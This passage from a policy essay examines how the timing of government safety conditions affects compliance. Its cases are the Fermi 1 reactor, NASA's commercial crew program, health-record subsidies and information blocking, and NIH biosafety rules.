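Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented. He read the law as requiring the safety finding before construction. He argued that this order mattered because, when millions have been invested, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He attributed this partly to the wish to salvage the investment and partly to the agency's own interest, since "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had made a similar argument in 1954, saying that a half-finished licensing process would put considerable pressure on the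 AEC to approve a plant it had already allowed a company to build.

Brennan and Douglas were partly answering different questions. Brennan was applying a rule about how judges should treat an agency when he said the Court could not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers, while Douglas was predicting how officials would behave. Building "at its own risk" meant that the company would lose its money if the AEC refused a license. But the AEC would also lose a project in its own program, one that its chairman had publicly supported, and a legal ban on considering the company's investment could not remove the AEC's own interest in the project.

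In the bargaining model, a company that has spent $44 million and thinks there is a 30 percent chance of refusal would pay up to about $13 million for safety changes that removed the risk. If it thinks the chance is 2 percent, it would pay less than $1 million. The company has $44 million at stake in both cases, so its willingness to comply depends on how likely it thinks the AEC is to refuse.

Some problems are also harder than others to fix when the finding comes late. When the plant was nearly complete, the AEC could still tell the company to change an instrument or add a control system, but it could not move the plant away from Detroit. If the main danger was the number of people nearby, the AEC had to set a condition before construction began.

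### What happened to Fermi 1

The company filled the main cooling system with sodium in December 1960, six months before the Supreme Court ruled, according to *Fermi*, a site history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work.

In October 1962 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards approved a first stage of operation for the reactor. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), the committee wrote that new data had removed its earlier reservations. Fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union had been running for some time, and the Idaho reactor had run with two new cores. The approval covered only 1 megawatt of heat, half a percent of the 200 megawatts the company eventually wanted. At that level the plant could safely run without some equipment it would need later, such as automatic controls.

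The Enrico Fermi reactor first sustained a chain reaction in August 1963 and ran at no more than 1 megawatt for over two years. The AEC licensed it for high power in December 1965. According to Costello's *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1969), operators then raised the power in steps, to 20 megawatts in January 1966, 67 in April and 100 in July.

In June, workers noticed that the sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20 to 25 percent hotter than that leaving others. In August the difference was 40 to 47 percent. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum 2016) reports that they suspected faulty sensors, so they moved four assemblies to other positions and restarted the reactor. On October 5 radiation alarms sounded while the reactor was at half its licensed power or less, and the operators shut it down. Two fuel assemblies had partly melted. The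 NRC says there was no abnormal release to the environment.

The loose piece of zirconium that had blocked about 97 percent of the sodium flowing to the two assemblies came from a safety measure added towards the end of construction. Builders had screwed six zirconium plates onto a metal cone at the bottom of the reactor vessel (Lochbaum 2013, *Meltdown Proof*). Touran (2022) dates the work to 1959. If the core ever melted, the plates would help the molten fuel spread out and cool. The advisory committee had asked in 1956 for assurance that falling pieces of the core could not collect and restart the chain reaction, though it is unclear whether its letter led to the plates. Two of the plates came loose. Engineers later concluded that the accident they were meant for, a complete loss of sodium flow, could not happen.

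Taking out the remaining plates was much harder than installing them because the vessel was now radioactive and full of sodium, which is opaque. Engineers built a mock-up for practice and a tool that could reach through holes less than two inches wide and melt the screw heads with an electric arc. They drained the vessel, prepared to cut into an inlet pipe, and planned to pull each plate out through it with a remotely controlled gripper. During practice the gripper's steel discs wore down, and the crew had to replace them. The company also installed a system to detect malfunctions sooner. The reactor restarted three years and nine months after the accident.

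Fermi 1 returned to full-power operation in November 1970, according to DTE Energy's *Fermi 1 Decommissioning License Termination Plan*. Two years later the Power Reactor Development Company decided to close it because it could not fully fund a six-year program with a new type of core. Its *Retirement of the Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1975) put the cost of decommissioning at $6.94 million, excluding later surveillance. The company bore a large loss, as Brennan had said it might, but the causes were the accident and a shortage of funds, not the AEC refusing a license.

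Much of this history supports Brennan. Useful evidence arrived during construction, and the AEC kept the reactor at very low power until the company was ready for more. The accident happened during a gradual increase in power, when mistakes were less dangerous than at full power. The committee also gave technical reasons for changing its mind, so the license is not evidence that the AEC gave in because the company had already invested in the reactor.

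But Fermi 1 did not test Douglas's prediction, because the AEC had reassuring evidence when it granted the license. It never had to decide on a finished reactor that its own experts considered unsafe, which was the situation he feared. His rule also might not have prevented the accident, because a full safety review in 1956 would have examined a design without the zirconium plates.

Brooks came closest to foreseeing what went wrong. The accident began with a few screws, the sort of small detail he had said a prototype would reveal. There was no prototype, so the problem was discovered in the plant itself, 30 miles from Detroit.

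The controversy also led Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, to say in August 1956 that he would ask Congress to consider separating the agency's promotional work from its licensing. Congress eventually separated them, and the split took effect in 1975. A regulator with no program of its own at stake has less reason to rescue a white elephant, so the reform probably raised p without changing the terms of any permit.

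### Why the cost of late requirements is disputed

At Fermi 1, an experimental plant, a late change mainly caused years of delay. Commercial plants faced late changes on a much larger scale. Most American nuclear plants were built between 1970 and 1990, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans* (2026). Regulators added safety requirements during construction, especially after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Construction costs rose steeply over the period, but how much of the increase came from late requirements is still disputed.

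Part of the difficulty is deciding which costs to attribute to regulation. Suppose a utility has borrowed $2 billion at 10 percent interest for a nearly finished plant. A new rule requires $50 million of changes to pipe supports, and the work delays opening by a year, adding $200 million in interest. Someone who blames regulation can count the whole $250 million. Another person looking at the same accounts might think a better-run utility would have fitted the changes into its schedule, and so count only $50 million and blame management for the rest.

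Comparing plants finished before and after a new rule doesn't fully solve this, because other things changed too. Inflation and interest rates were high in the 1970s, and some utilities slowed construction because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. A careful estimate would have to separate these influences and distinguish between rules that applied from the design stage and rules that forced a retrofit. Retrofit rules matter most for the timing of conditions. In the example, interest makes up four-fifths of the cost, and the utility would have paid almost none of it if the same rule had applied while the plant was still being designed.

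A plant can still be expensive when safety is settled before construction. Since 1989 the NRC has offered companies a combined license to build and operate, which is close to the order Douglas wanted. The two newest large reactors in the United States, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, had such licenses, and they were still years late and billions of dollars over budget. Energy Secretary Chris Wright blames bad planning, supply chain problems and the Covid-19 pandemic. Wright is promoting more reactors of the same design, so he has a reason to emphasize causes that may not recur. But the overruns show that a large cost increase is not by itself evidence of a late safety rule.

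### NASA's two kinds of agreement

NASA, the US space agency, also postponed its binding safety requirements, but it kept most of its money for the later stage. When the space shuttle retired in 2011, the agency had no American vehicle to take astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA had been paying companies since 2005 to develop spacecraft whose services it could later buy.

NASA used Space Act agreements, which pay a company when it completes a milestone. The companies controlled their own designs and, as GAO pointed out in 2011, did not have to follow the quality assurance rules that apply to government contracts. NASA hoped this freedom would encourage innovation and create a commercial market. Its policy allowed such agreements only when a contract, grant or cooperative agreement could not achieve the agency's aims.

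By the end of October 2011, NASA had paid companies $833.1 million for milestones on cargo and crew vehicles, and they could earn another $248.3 million by mid-2012, according to GAO. NASA had therefore spent 77 percent of the money in these agreements without being able to require the companies to follow its contract rules. This was more serious for crew vehicles than for cargo vehicles, because a failure could kill people.

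NASA's lawyers had also concluded that the agency could not meet its safety requirements for human spaceflight under Space Act agreements, as Physics Today's *NASA's private-public partnership faces challenges* reports. NASA had planned to move to ordinary contracts for the next phase, but on December 15, 2011, it announced that it would keep using the agreements until the certification phase, then due to begin in 2014, when it said it could fully ensure safety. In a statement quoted in NASA Watch's *NASA Takes Next Step in Developing Commercial Crew Program*, NASA said the agreements would let it keep more partners and adjust milestones and funding. Ralph Hall, who chaired the House science committee, objected that NASA could not impose its safety requirements through the agreements.

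The companies did have a standard to design to, though. Under *Section 18341* of the U.S. Code, NASA could not support later crew vehicles until it had completed its human-rating requirements, the rules a vehicle must satisfy before it carries astronauts. A company that hoped for a contract had a strong reason to design to these requirements, and the later contracts made them binding.

| Stage | What NASA paid for | Were the crew safety requirements binding? |
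|---|---|---|
| Space Act agreements, from 2010 | Design work, tests and hardware, by milestone | No |
| First certification contracts, from December 2012 | Companies' plans for proving that their vehicles met the requirements | Not yet, but NASA reviewed the plans |
| Main certification contracts, from September 2014 | Finished vehicles, test flights and missions to the station | Yes |

The main contracts were worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and $2.6 billion to SpaceX, several times what the earlier agreements had paid. NASA therefore still had most of its money when it began to enforce the requirements, unlike the government in the factory model.

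The companies still had to redo some work. SpaceX designed its capsule to land on its own thrusters and presented that design to the public in 2014. In 2017 it switched to parachutes, because proving that a powered landing was safe enough for a crew would have taken too much effort. The capsule first carried astronauts in 2020, about three years later than NASA had hoped, though Congress had also given the program less money in its early years than NASA requested. Boeing found in 2023 that it had used flammable tape throughout its capsule and that part of its parachute system was weaker than it had believed. It had to fix both before the capsule could carry a crew.

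In 2024 two astronauts flew to the space station in Boeing's capsule, which had thruster failures and helium leaks on the way. NASA had spent billions of dollars on the capsule and had strong reason to want it to succeed, but it sent the capsule home empty, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule. Douglas had doubted that an agency would make such a decision.

NASA could refuse partly because it had a second supplier. When it first signed the agreements for its cargo program, other vehicles could supply the station, and it was willing to accept the risks of limited control over the companies. GAO's *NASA Taking Measures to Manage Delays and Risks* reports that as those alternatives disappeared, NASA became less willing to accept the risks and took steps to reduce them. GAO also warned that the government might have to invest more because its need was critical. The loss of alternatives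 had increased the danger of hold-up.

The AEC had no equivalent of a second capsule, because none of the other reactors in its program could replace a breeder near Detroit. An agency that pays two companies to develop a technology spends more at the start, but it can reject one of them at the end. The evidence comes from a single program, in which SpaceX had already built a cargo capsule, so another agency might pay two companies and still end up with no safe product.

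### Buying reactor parts before choosing sites

The Department of Energy (2026) is now financing nuclear plants in yet another sequence. On June 23 it announced a conditional commitment to lend $17.5 billion for reactor parts that take a long time to make. The loans would support ten reactors at five sites, partly to supply power to data centers. Seven utilities and energy companies had signed letters of intent that identified possible sites. The department planned to choose five of them but had not done so, and it would not name the companies. It hopes that ordering the parts early will bring the reactors into service up to three years sooner.

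The plan avoids Fermi 1's main difficulty because it uses an existing design. All ten reactors would be Westinghouse AP1000s, the model already running at Vogtle, so operators have the kind of experience Brooks wanted from a prototype. The open safety questions mostly concern the sites, such as flooding, earthquakes and evacuation. A standard design should also make it easier to send the parts elsewhere if a site is unsuitable. There are seven candidate sites for five places, so officials have some room to reject one without wasting what they have bought.

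That room disappears if more than two candidates drop out. The government would then have financed components for reactors that have no site, and officials would have a strong interest in approving a doubtful one. The administration's target of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030 adds to the pressure. But the agency that licenses the reactors is separate from the one lending the money, which would not have been the case in the AEC's day.

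Westinghouse and its partner must each commit $500 million to a project before they can draw on the project's loan of up to $3.5 billion. With the full loan, the government would still provide about 78 percent of the money for the parts. If it had first claim on the parts, it would start to lose money once their value fell by more than 22 percent, which could happen quickly to specialized equipment that has no plant to go into. Wright described the risk to taxpayers as "very, very low".

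The loans would not pay for construction, so each project will need much more money later, and whoever provides it can set further conditions. When the Energy Department announced the loans, it had not signed the final agreements, and it said that the borrowers still had to meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions. It could therefore still require them to keep the parts usable at other sites and to agree in advance on who would pay if the NRC rejected a part.

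## Requirements that followed adoption: electronic health records

The US program for electronic health records paid thousands of hospitals and hundreds of thousands of doctors, whereas NASA bought its crew spacecraft from two companies and could examine each finished capsule before putting astronauts in it. The health records program first paid recipients to install and use record systems, and did not seriously require those systems to exchange records with each other until later. By then, hospitals had adapted the systems to their own wards and could not easily replace them.

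### Payments that fell as the requirements rose

Congress passed the HITECH Act in February 2009 as part of an economic stimulus law. It authorized tens of billions of dollars for hospitals and doctors that adopted certified electronic records. To qualify, they also had to show "meaningful use" of the records, under standards that the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) planned to raise in three stages. According to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*, Stage 1 had 15 core objectives for doctors, mostly about recording and reporting clinical information electronically, and Stage 2 required more capabilities and encouraged doctors to use the information to improve care.

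Congress did not write these stages into the statute, as it later did with the clean-energy thresholds. CMS wrote each one as it went along, while the payments followed a schedule that Congress had already fixed. A doctor who joined through Medicare in 2011 could earn up to $44,000:

| Year | Stage that applied | Maximum payment | Share of the total paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1 | $18,000 | 41% |
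| 2012 | 1 | $12,000 | 68% |
| 2013 | 1 | $8,000 | 86% |
| 2014 | 2 | $4,000 | 95% |
| 2015 | 2 | $2,000 | 100% |

Medicare's incentive payments to hospitals also shrank each year, so a hospital that started in 2011 could collect 90 percent of its total before Stage 2 applied to it.

Congress had also set penalties for doctors and hospitals that did not meet the standards. Medicare began cutting their payments in 2015, and the cut for doctors grew from 1 percent to 3 percent by 2017. A doctor who billed Medicare $200,000 a year would lose $6,000 at the 3 percent rate, more than either of the last two payments in the table. CMS could therefore still withhold money after it had paid the subsidies, and it could redefine meaningful use for later years, much as federal officials had raised their demands on Southern school districts each year.

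In practice, CMS often relaxed the requirements. When vendors were late with upgraded software in 2014, it let many recipients keep using the Stage 1 objectives. Doctors had been required to have 5 percent of their patients view, download or send their own records, but the next year CMS reduced this to one patient for 2015 and 2016.

Hospitals alone received about $21 billion, according to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017). The Congressional Budget Office had expected net payments of about $30 billion for the whole program. Later totals that include payments to doctors usually exceed $35 billion.

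### How much adoption the money caused

The share of nonfederal hospitals with electronic records rose from 9.4 percent in 2008 to 83.8 percent in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* reports that adoption rose by 87 percentage points among hospitals and 61 among office-based doctors between 2008 and 2021. That paper's figures are based on systems with certain basic functions until 2013 and on certified systems after that, so 2008 and 2021 are not strictly comparable.

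Some of this would have happened anyway. To estimate how much, Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and a colleague at Harvard compared short-term acute care hospitals, the only ones eligible for the payments, with others such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Adoption among eligible hospitals grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. Growth therefore increased by 11 points among eligible hospitals and by 3.2 among ineligible ones. In Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*, Adler-Milstein attributes the difference of nearly eight points to HITECH.

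If that difference held in each of the five years from 2011 to 2015, the program accounts for about 39 of the roughly 71 percentage points that eligible hospitals gained. The other 32 or so points represent hospitals that would have adopted electronic records without the program, and the government paid them too.

The estimate assumes that ineligible hospitals show what eligible ones would have done without the money. That is doubtful, because eligible hospitals were already adopting faster, and a new technology often spreads slowly at first and then quickly. Their adoption may have been about to speed up anyway, which would make 39 points too high. The estimate could also be too low, if some ineligible hospitals bought systems because the hospitals that sent them patients had done so. Still, the gap is large and appears when the payments start, so it is hard to believe the money made no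 difference.

The evidence on doctors is weaker. Stephen Mennemeyer and his coauthors fitted models that separate early adoption ("innovation") from adoption by people who follow others ("imitation"). Medical Xpress (2015) reports that they found mostly imitation and concluded that the payments had a weak effect. But their imitation category also includes doctors responding to mandates, and Medicare had already announced its penalties, so some of the imitation may have been a response to the program.

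Hospitals and Southern school districts also both seem to have concentrated on what their programs required. Hospitals adopted the functions required for meaningful use before more advanced ones, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions*, and the school districts had done about as much as their grants required. The weak early requirement for exchange therefore mattered more, because hospitals were unlikely to build much beyond the minimum.

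### One test, which could fail

HITECH defined a meaningful user partly as one whose system was connected in a way that allowed the electronic exchange of health information. CMS had to turn this into a requirement doctors could meet in 2011. Its Stage 1 rule required doctors to test once whether their system could send key clinical information to another provider, and even an unsuccessful test counted. CMS dropped the test in 2013, and Stage 2 replaced it with a requirement that doctors and hospitals send an electronic summary for more than 10 percent of the patients they referred or transferred elsewhere.

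The standard was low partly for technical reasons. A doctor can record prescriptions electronically without anyone else's help, but can't send an electronic record to a clinic that still uses paper. In 2011 most providers had few others to exchange records with, so a demanding target would have penalized early adopters because other providers were slower to switch.

Hospitals also had financial reasons not to exchange records. A hospital pays for its own connection, but much of the benefit goes to patients, insurers and other hospitals, including competitors. Patients can also change hospitals more easily when their records move easily. The program paid hospitals and doctors, but software vendors largely determined whether records could move. The vendors received no program payments that CMS could withhold, so the government could impose requirements on them only through certification, the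 federal test that a product had to pass before its buyers could claim the money.

### Why exchange became harder to demand

To share records well, two systems need a secure way to send files, a common format, and the same codes for the same things. If one hospital files a potassium test under a local code, another hospital may be able to open the document, but its software can't add the result to the patient's chart or use it to warn about a drug. Hospitals customize their systems to suit their own staff, so even two customers of the same vendor may use different codes.

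The number of connections makes this worse. Connecting every pair of hospitals with different systems takes 45 connections for 10 hospitals and 4,950 for 100. With one common standard, 100 hospitals need 100 adaptations, one per system. In 2008, fewer than one hospital in ten had electronic records, so most of the systems that would have to meet such a standard were not yet installed. By 2015, most hospitals would have had to retrofit. C in the bargaining model had risen, largely because the government had created path dependence by paying hospitals to adopt quickly.

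Hospitals could not easily solve the problem by changing vendors, because they would have to move years of records, rebuild links to laboratories and billing systems, and retrain nearly everyone. In the mid-2010s, Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, put the cost of moving to a system from Epic, the largest vendor, at about $1.2 billion. Such projects include much more than software, so the figure is a poor measure of the cost of exchange alone, but it helps explain why a hospital might put up with bad connections for years.

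Epic and Oracle Health (formerly Cerner) now supply most American hospitals. This concentration has some advantages for exchanging records. Hospitals with the same vendor can usually do so fairly easily, and regulators have fewer companies to deal with. However, a vendor that dominates a region benefits when records are hard to get from other systems, because hospitals that want to share with their neighbors then have a reason to buy the same product.

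The best evidence for this comes from a survey analyzed by the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). In 2021, 42 percent of hospitals said they had seen what might be information blocking, meaning practices that interfere with access to electronic health information or its exchange. Hospitals whose vendors had small national market shares were more likely to report it. These hospitals may differ in other ways, such as having fewer technical staff, so this doesn't prove that large vendors caused the problem. Of all responding hospitals, 36 percent thought health care providers, too, had engaged in information blocking.

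### Banning information blocking

Congress banned information blocking in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, about eight years after HITECH. The ban took effect more than four years after the Act passed, and officials began acting against vendors more than nine years after it passed.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Congress passes the ban |
| April 2021 | ONC's rules take effect, covering only a core set of data |
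| October 2022 | The limit to core data ends |
| September 2023 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation become available against developers of certified software and against exchanges |
| Mid-2024 | Medicare penalties for providers take effect |
| September 2025 | The health department (HHS) makes enforcement a priority |
| February 2026 | ONC begins sending letters of nonconformity to vendors |

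The letters were announced on February 11, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The rules are complicated partly because withholding records can be legitimate. The department's inspector general lists exceptions for protecting privacy and security, among others (HHS OIG, 2025). The standard for a doctor or hospital is also demanding. Officials must show that the provider knew the practice was unreasonable and likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of records, according to the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte's *HHS announces information blocking enforcement "crackdown"*. When the firm wrote, after the September 2025 announcement, the inspector general had not made public any investigation or penalty under the 2023 rule.

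Leavitt Partners' *The Block Stops Here* (2025), a consultancy paper, blamed the delay on inadequate enforcement resources and said that unclear wording in the statute had made it hard for HHS to set penalties for every type of provider.

An early tally in ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* shows 274 claims of possible information blocking since April 2021, about three-quarters of them from patients or their representatives. The total had reached 2,450 by October 2026, according to *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (Reynolds, 2026). These are allegations, and many may prove mistaken or involve lawful conduct.

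Doctors found to have blocked information lose their status as meaningful users for the period rather than paying a fine. This lowers their Medicare pay, and ONC publishes their names. The government is reusing the condition it once attached to the subsidy. Because Medicare still pays providers every year, as it did during hospital desegregation, the government can penalize conduct that HITECH's payments did not address.

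Vendors face a different sanction. Healthcare Dive reports that ONC could withdraw a product's certification and is working with CMS to withhold incentive payments from customers who use the product. Thomas Keane, who heads ONC, said the office would first let a vendor respond, then agree on a plan to correct the problem, and withdraw certification only if the vendor failed to follow the plan.

Withdrawing certification is a very large threat, but ONC may find it hard to carry out against a large vendor. Hundreds of hospitals that could not switch systems quickly could lose money through no fault of their own. Medicare can protect them with hardship exemptions, but these would also remove much of the pressure on the vendor. Switching costs therefore lower p as well as raising C. ONC would probably find it easier to decertify a small vendor, although a large one can impede the exchange of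 many more records.

Fines avoid this problem because they fall on the vendor, but their size is uncertain. Keane was pleased that the law "doesn't say exactly what an instance constitutes", since penalties could then be very large. If a vendor refuses 500 requests under a single policy, the maximum fine could be $1 million or $500 million, depending on whether officials count the policy or each refusal as an instance. That uncertainty may frighten vendors, but it also lets them dispute the count in court.

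### Fewer complaints from hospitals, and fewer tests for vendors

Reports of information blocking fell before the government had publicly penalized anyone. ONC's *Trends in Hospital Leaders' Perceptions of Information Blocking* found that 19 percent of hospitals perceived an instance in 2025, less than half the 2021 share. Among health information exchanges, which pass records between providers, the share fell from more than 90 percent in 2019 to 71 percent in 2025, according to *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026), which adds that some companies may still be blocking information often.

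The ban may have helped, since vendors and hospitals had years to prepare for penalties. But sharing records was also becoming easier for other reasons. A national record-sharing framework, TEFCA, opened in late 2023, and *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* (Olsen, 2026) describes a sharp rise in the records moving through it. The surveys record what hospitals and exchanges perceived, not how many records anyone withheld. They also have no comparison group, so they can't separate the ban's effect from those of better technology and growing familiarity.

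In October 2026 ONC cut 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revised seven more, which it expects to save $1.5 billion (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It postponed a decision on its proposal to tighten some exceptions to the information blocking ban, including the one for requests that are infeasible to meet. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, had raised concerns about the proposal and welcomed the delay. Vendors now have fewer tests to pass before they sell a product, so the government relies more on punishing bad conduct afterwards, and it still has only a very short record of doing so.

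### Could the government have asked for exchange at the start?

People who defend the original sequence have a good case. The technical standards for exchange were immature in 2009. Officials accepted two competing formats for patient summaries in Stage 1, and work on FHIR, the standard that most modern exchange tools use, did not begin until 2011. A strict rule might have locked in a format that soon became obsolete. This is Collingridge's dilemma, and officials did lack the knowledge they needed, unlike in the case of hospital segregation.

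Stricter terms might also have slowed adoption. *Facilitating Ambulatory Electronic Health Record System Implementation* reports that only 27 percent of office-based doctors who planned to apply for the money had systems that could meet even the Stage 1 objectives. Without many electronic records, there would have been little to exchange. Waiting for perfect standards could have delayed the program until 2015 or later.

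Adler-Milstein defended the spending on similar grounds in Medical Xpress (2017). She conceded that it might not feel like money well spent at the time, but predicted that it would a decade later, as people improved the systems. Nearly ten years on, adoption is almost universal among hospitals and exchange has grown, which supports her prediction. But even if the spending proves worthwhile, a different sequence might have cost less.

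Existing research can't show whether requiring hospitals to exchange records from the start would have changed the outcome. Studies can compare hospitals that received the money with hospitals that did not, because Congress left some out, but no group received the money on that condition. It is also unclear how much of the later trouble came from the weak early rule, since competing hospitals and vendors would have had reasons to withhold records under any schedule. The strongest evidence that the sequence mattered is indirect. Hospitals did what the program required first, and most of the money had gone out before exchange was a serious requirement.

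Congress and CMS also had options in 2009 between strict exchange rules and almost none. CMS could not have put a mature standard into Stage 1, but Congress could have kept more of each subsidy for a later stage and paid it once doctors and hospitals were exchanging records. They would then have had less money when they were buying equipment, so some might not have joined. A less demanding option was to require every certified product to export a patient's complete record in a format that its maker had documented. This would not have made records easy to combine, but it would have made it easier to leave a vendor, without requiring agreement on a national format. ONC adopted such a requirement in its 2020 rules, and vendors had until the end of 2023 to comply, more than twelve years after the first payments.

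## Safety rules attached to research grants

Medicare's extra payments for electronic records ended after a few years, but the same laboratories apply for research funding repeatedly. A typical NIH research grant lasts four or five years, after which the scientist has to compete for another. NIH also commits the money one year at a time, and its staff read a progress report before they issue the next year's notice of award.

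Each grant renewal is a new agreement that can carry new conditions, so S, the money at stake in the bargaining model, rises again instead of shrinking towards zero. C, the cost of complying, also tends to stay low, because a laboratory can usually change its procedures more cheaply than a factory can move its machinery.

An agency can apply a new safety rule faster through yearly notices than through new and renewed grants alone. Suppose it funds 1,000 five-year grants with evenly spread starting dates. A rule added only to new and renewed grants would cover 200 of them after one year and all of them after five, while a rule added to every yearly notice would cover all 1,000 within twelve months. But the faster method changes projects after scientists have hired people and begun experiments, so it resembles a late condition and can cause the same waste and resentment.

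### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Nobody knew whether the results could be dangerous. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. They also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines. The moratorium had no legal force, yet no scientist is known to have broken it. The field was small, its leaders had signed the letter, and scientists expected the pause to be short.

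In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger, but that researchers should not yet do the riskiest experiments. NIH turned this voluntary agreement into detailed guidelines, issued them in June 1976, and made following them a condition of its funding.

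NIH had too few staff to inspect laboratories across the country, so it made each institution responsible for its own. A university that wanted a grant had to set up a committee to review the proposed work and check that the laboratory was suitable. In 1978 Joseph Califano, by then secretary of health, education and welfare, required these committees to include people from outside the institution. The system still works in much the same way. According to NIH's (2026) comparison of current and proposed rules, each institution must register its committee, send NIH an annual update, and report serious accidents and violations within thirty days, or immediately for some exposures.

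Review by a committee of colleagues is weak in one respect, because it depends on scientists to describe their own work honestly. The penalty for breaking the rules came through funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost part of his federal funding, and NIH closely supervised the rest. NIH could impose this supervision because he still wanted grants.

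Over the following years, experiments and expert reviews suggested that the danger was much smaller than the Asilomar group had feared. NIH relaxed the guidelines several times from 1978 on, and by 1982 it had dropped the outright prohibitions and exempted much routine work, though its advisory committee refused that year to make the whole system voluntary. This is an encouraging case for Collingridge's dilemma because NIH imposed a strict condition before it understood the hazard, and could then easily correct its mistake by revising a document. Some scientists still thought the burden had been too great, among them James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and came to regret it.

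The NIH guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research at an institution that took NIH money for it, even projects that someone else paid for, but a company with no federal grant could ignore them. NIH could not extend the rules to such companies because it had no general power to regulate laboratories. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to everyone. None became law, partly because scientists lobbied against them and partly because fears about the research were fading. Companies generally said they would follow the guidelines anyway, and NIH opened a voluntary registration scheme for them. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that applied the NIH rules, with some additions, to every laboratory in the city.

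NIH now wants to replace the guidelines. In August 2026 it published a draft policy that would cover research with nearly all biological hazards while, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), reducing administrative requirements for low-risk work. Comments closed on October 19. Compliance would remain a term of award. Each institution would have to submit a written assurance of compliance for NIH's approval, and the assurance would expire after four years. This would give NIH a regular opportunity to question an institution's safety arrangements as a whole, separately from the renewal of any one grant.

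### The genome project's ethics budget

Watson later ran the NIH side of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. In 1988 he announced that part of its budget would go to studying the project's ethical and social consequences. NIH first set aside about 3 percent of its genome money for this, then 5 percent, which Congress made the legal minimum in 1993. The program was called ELSI, for ethical, legal and social implications.

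This funding was hardly a condition on Mazzucato and Rodrik's definition. It paid lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to study questions such as whether insurers would use genetic tests to turn people away. Laboratories that sequenced DNA did not have to change how they worked, and nobody could lose a grant over what the studies found. The early date protected the program's funding, since its share grew with the project, but it gave the studies no power over the research they examined.

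Evaluations of the program were mixed. In 1992 a House committee criticized it for having no good way to turn research into policy. The program's working group of outside experts was supposed to help, but in 1996 a committee that reviewed the program for NIH and the Department of Energy concluded that one body could not both guide a research program and develop public policy. NIH dissolved the working group the next year.

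The program's defenders can point to laws against genetic discrimination. Members of the working group helped develop proposals to limit insurers' use of genetic information, and a 1996 health insurance law included some of these protections. In 2008 the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act barred health insurers and employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information. It is hard to say how much the program contributed to these laws, because patient groups and members of Congress campaigned for the same protections, and the 2008 law took thirteen years to pass. At the least, the program trained many of the people who advised on them. The laws regulate how insurers and employers use genetic information and did not change how the project itself worked.

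The project imposed one strict duty on its scientists, through a separate policy. At a 1996 meeting in Bermuda, the leaders of the sequencing effort agreed that laboratories should release new sequence data within about a day, and the American funders wrote rapid release into their sequencing grants. Laboratories had reason to comply because they needed continued funding and anyone could check the public database for their data. Celera, a private company competing to sequence the same genome, had no such grant and published its data on its own terms.

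### Dangerous pathogens

Some scientists alter viruses and bacteria to learn which changes would make them more dangerous. Supporters say the work helps with vaccines and disease surveillance, while critics fear an accident or deliberate misuse. In October 2014, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories that summer, the White House announced that the government would release no new money for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

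For projects already under way, the government only encouraged a voluntary pause. NIH wrote to the scientists concerned, who had good reason to agree because NIH would decide on their funding for the next year. Francis Collins, then NIH director, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects. Some researchers complained that it was holding up work needed to test treatments, and NIH let ten of the projects resume as exceptions. The other eleven waited up to three years. The government had paused a broad range of projects first and identified the harmless and useful ones afterwards, and the scientists bore the burden of the delay.

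The White House published guidance for a review system in January 2017. That December, NIH's parent department, HHS, adopted a framework based on the guidance, and NIH lifted the pause. A panel of officials from across HHS was to review the riskiest proposals before NIH funded them. But NIH staff decided which proposals to send, and they sent only a handful over the next several years.

A grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that studied bat viruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, China, shows that yearly renewal lets an agency add safety terms but does not ensure that it monitors compliance. In 2016, before releasing the next year's money, NIH staff asked whether the planned work fell under the pause. They decided it did not, but added a term requiring EcoHealth to stop and tell NIH at once if an altered virus grew much faster than expected. NIH later said EcoHealth had failed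 to report such a result promptly. EcoHealth disagreed, saying it had put the result in its 2018 progress report. In 2023 the department's inspector general found that NIH had not monitored the grant effectively. NIH says the viruses in these experiments were too different from the one that caused Covid-19 to have been its source.

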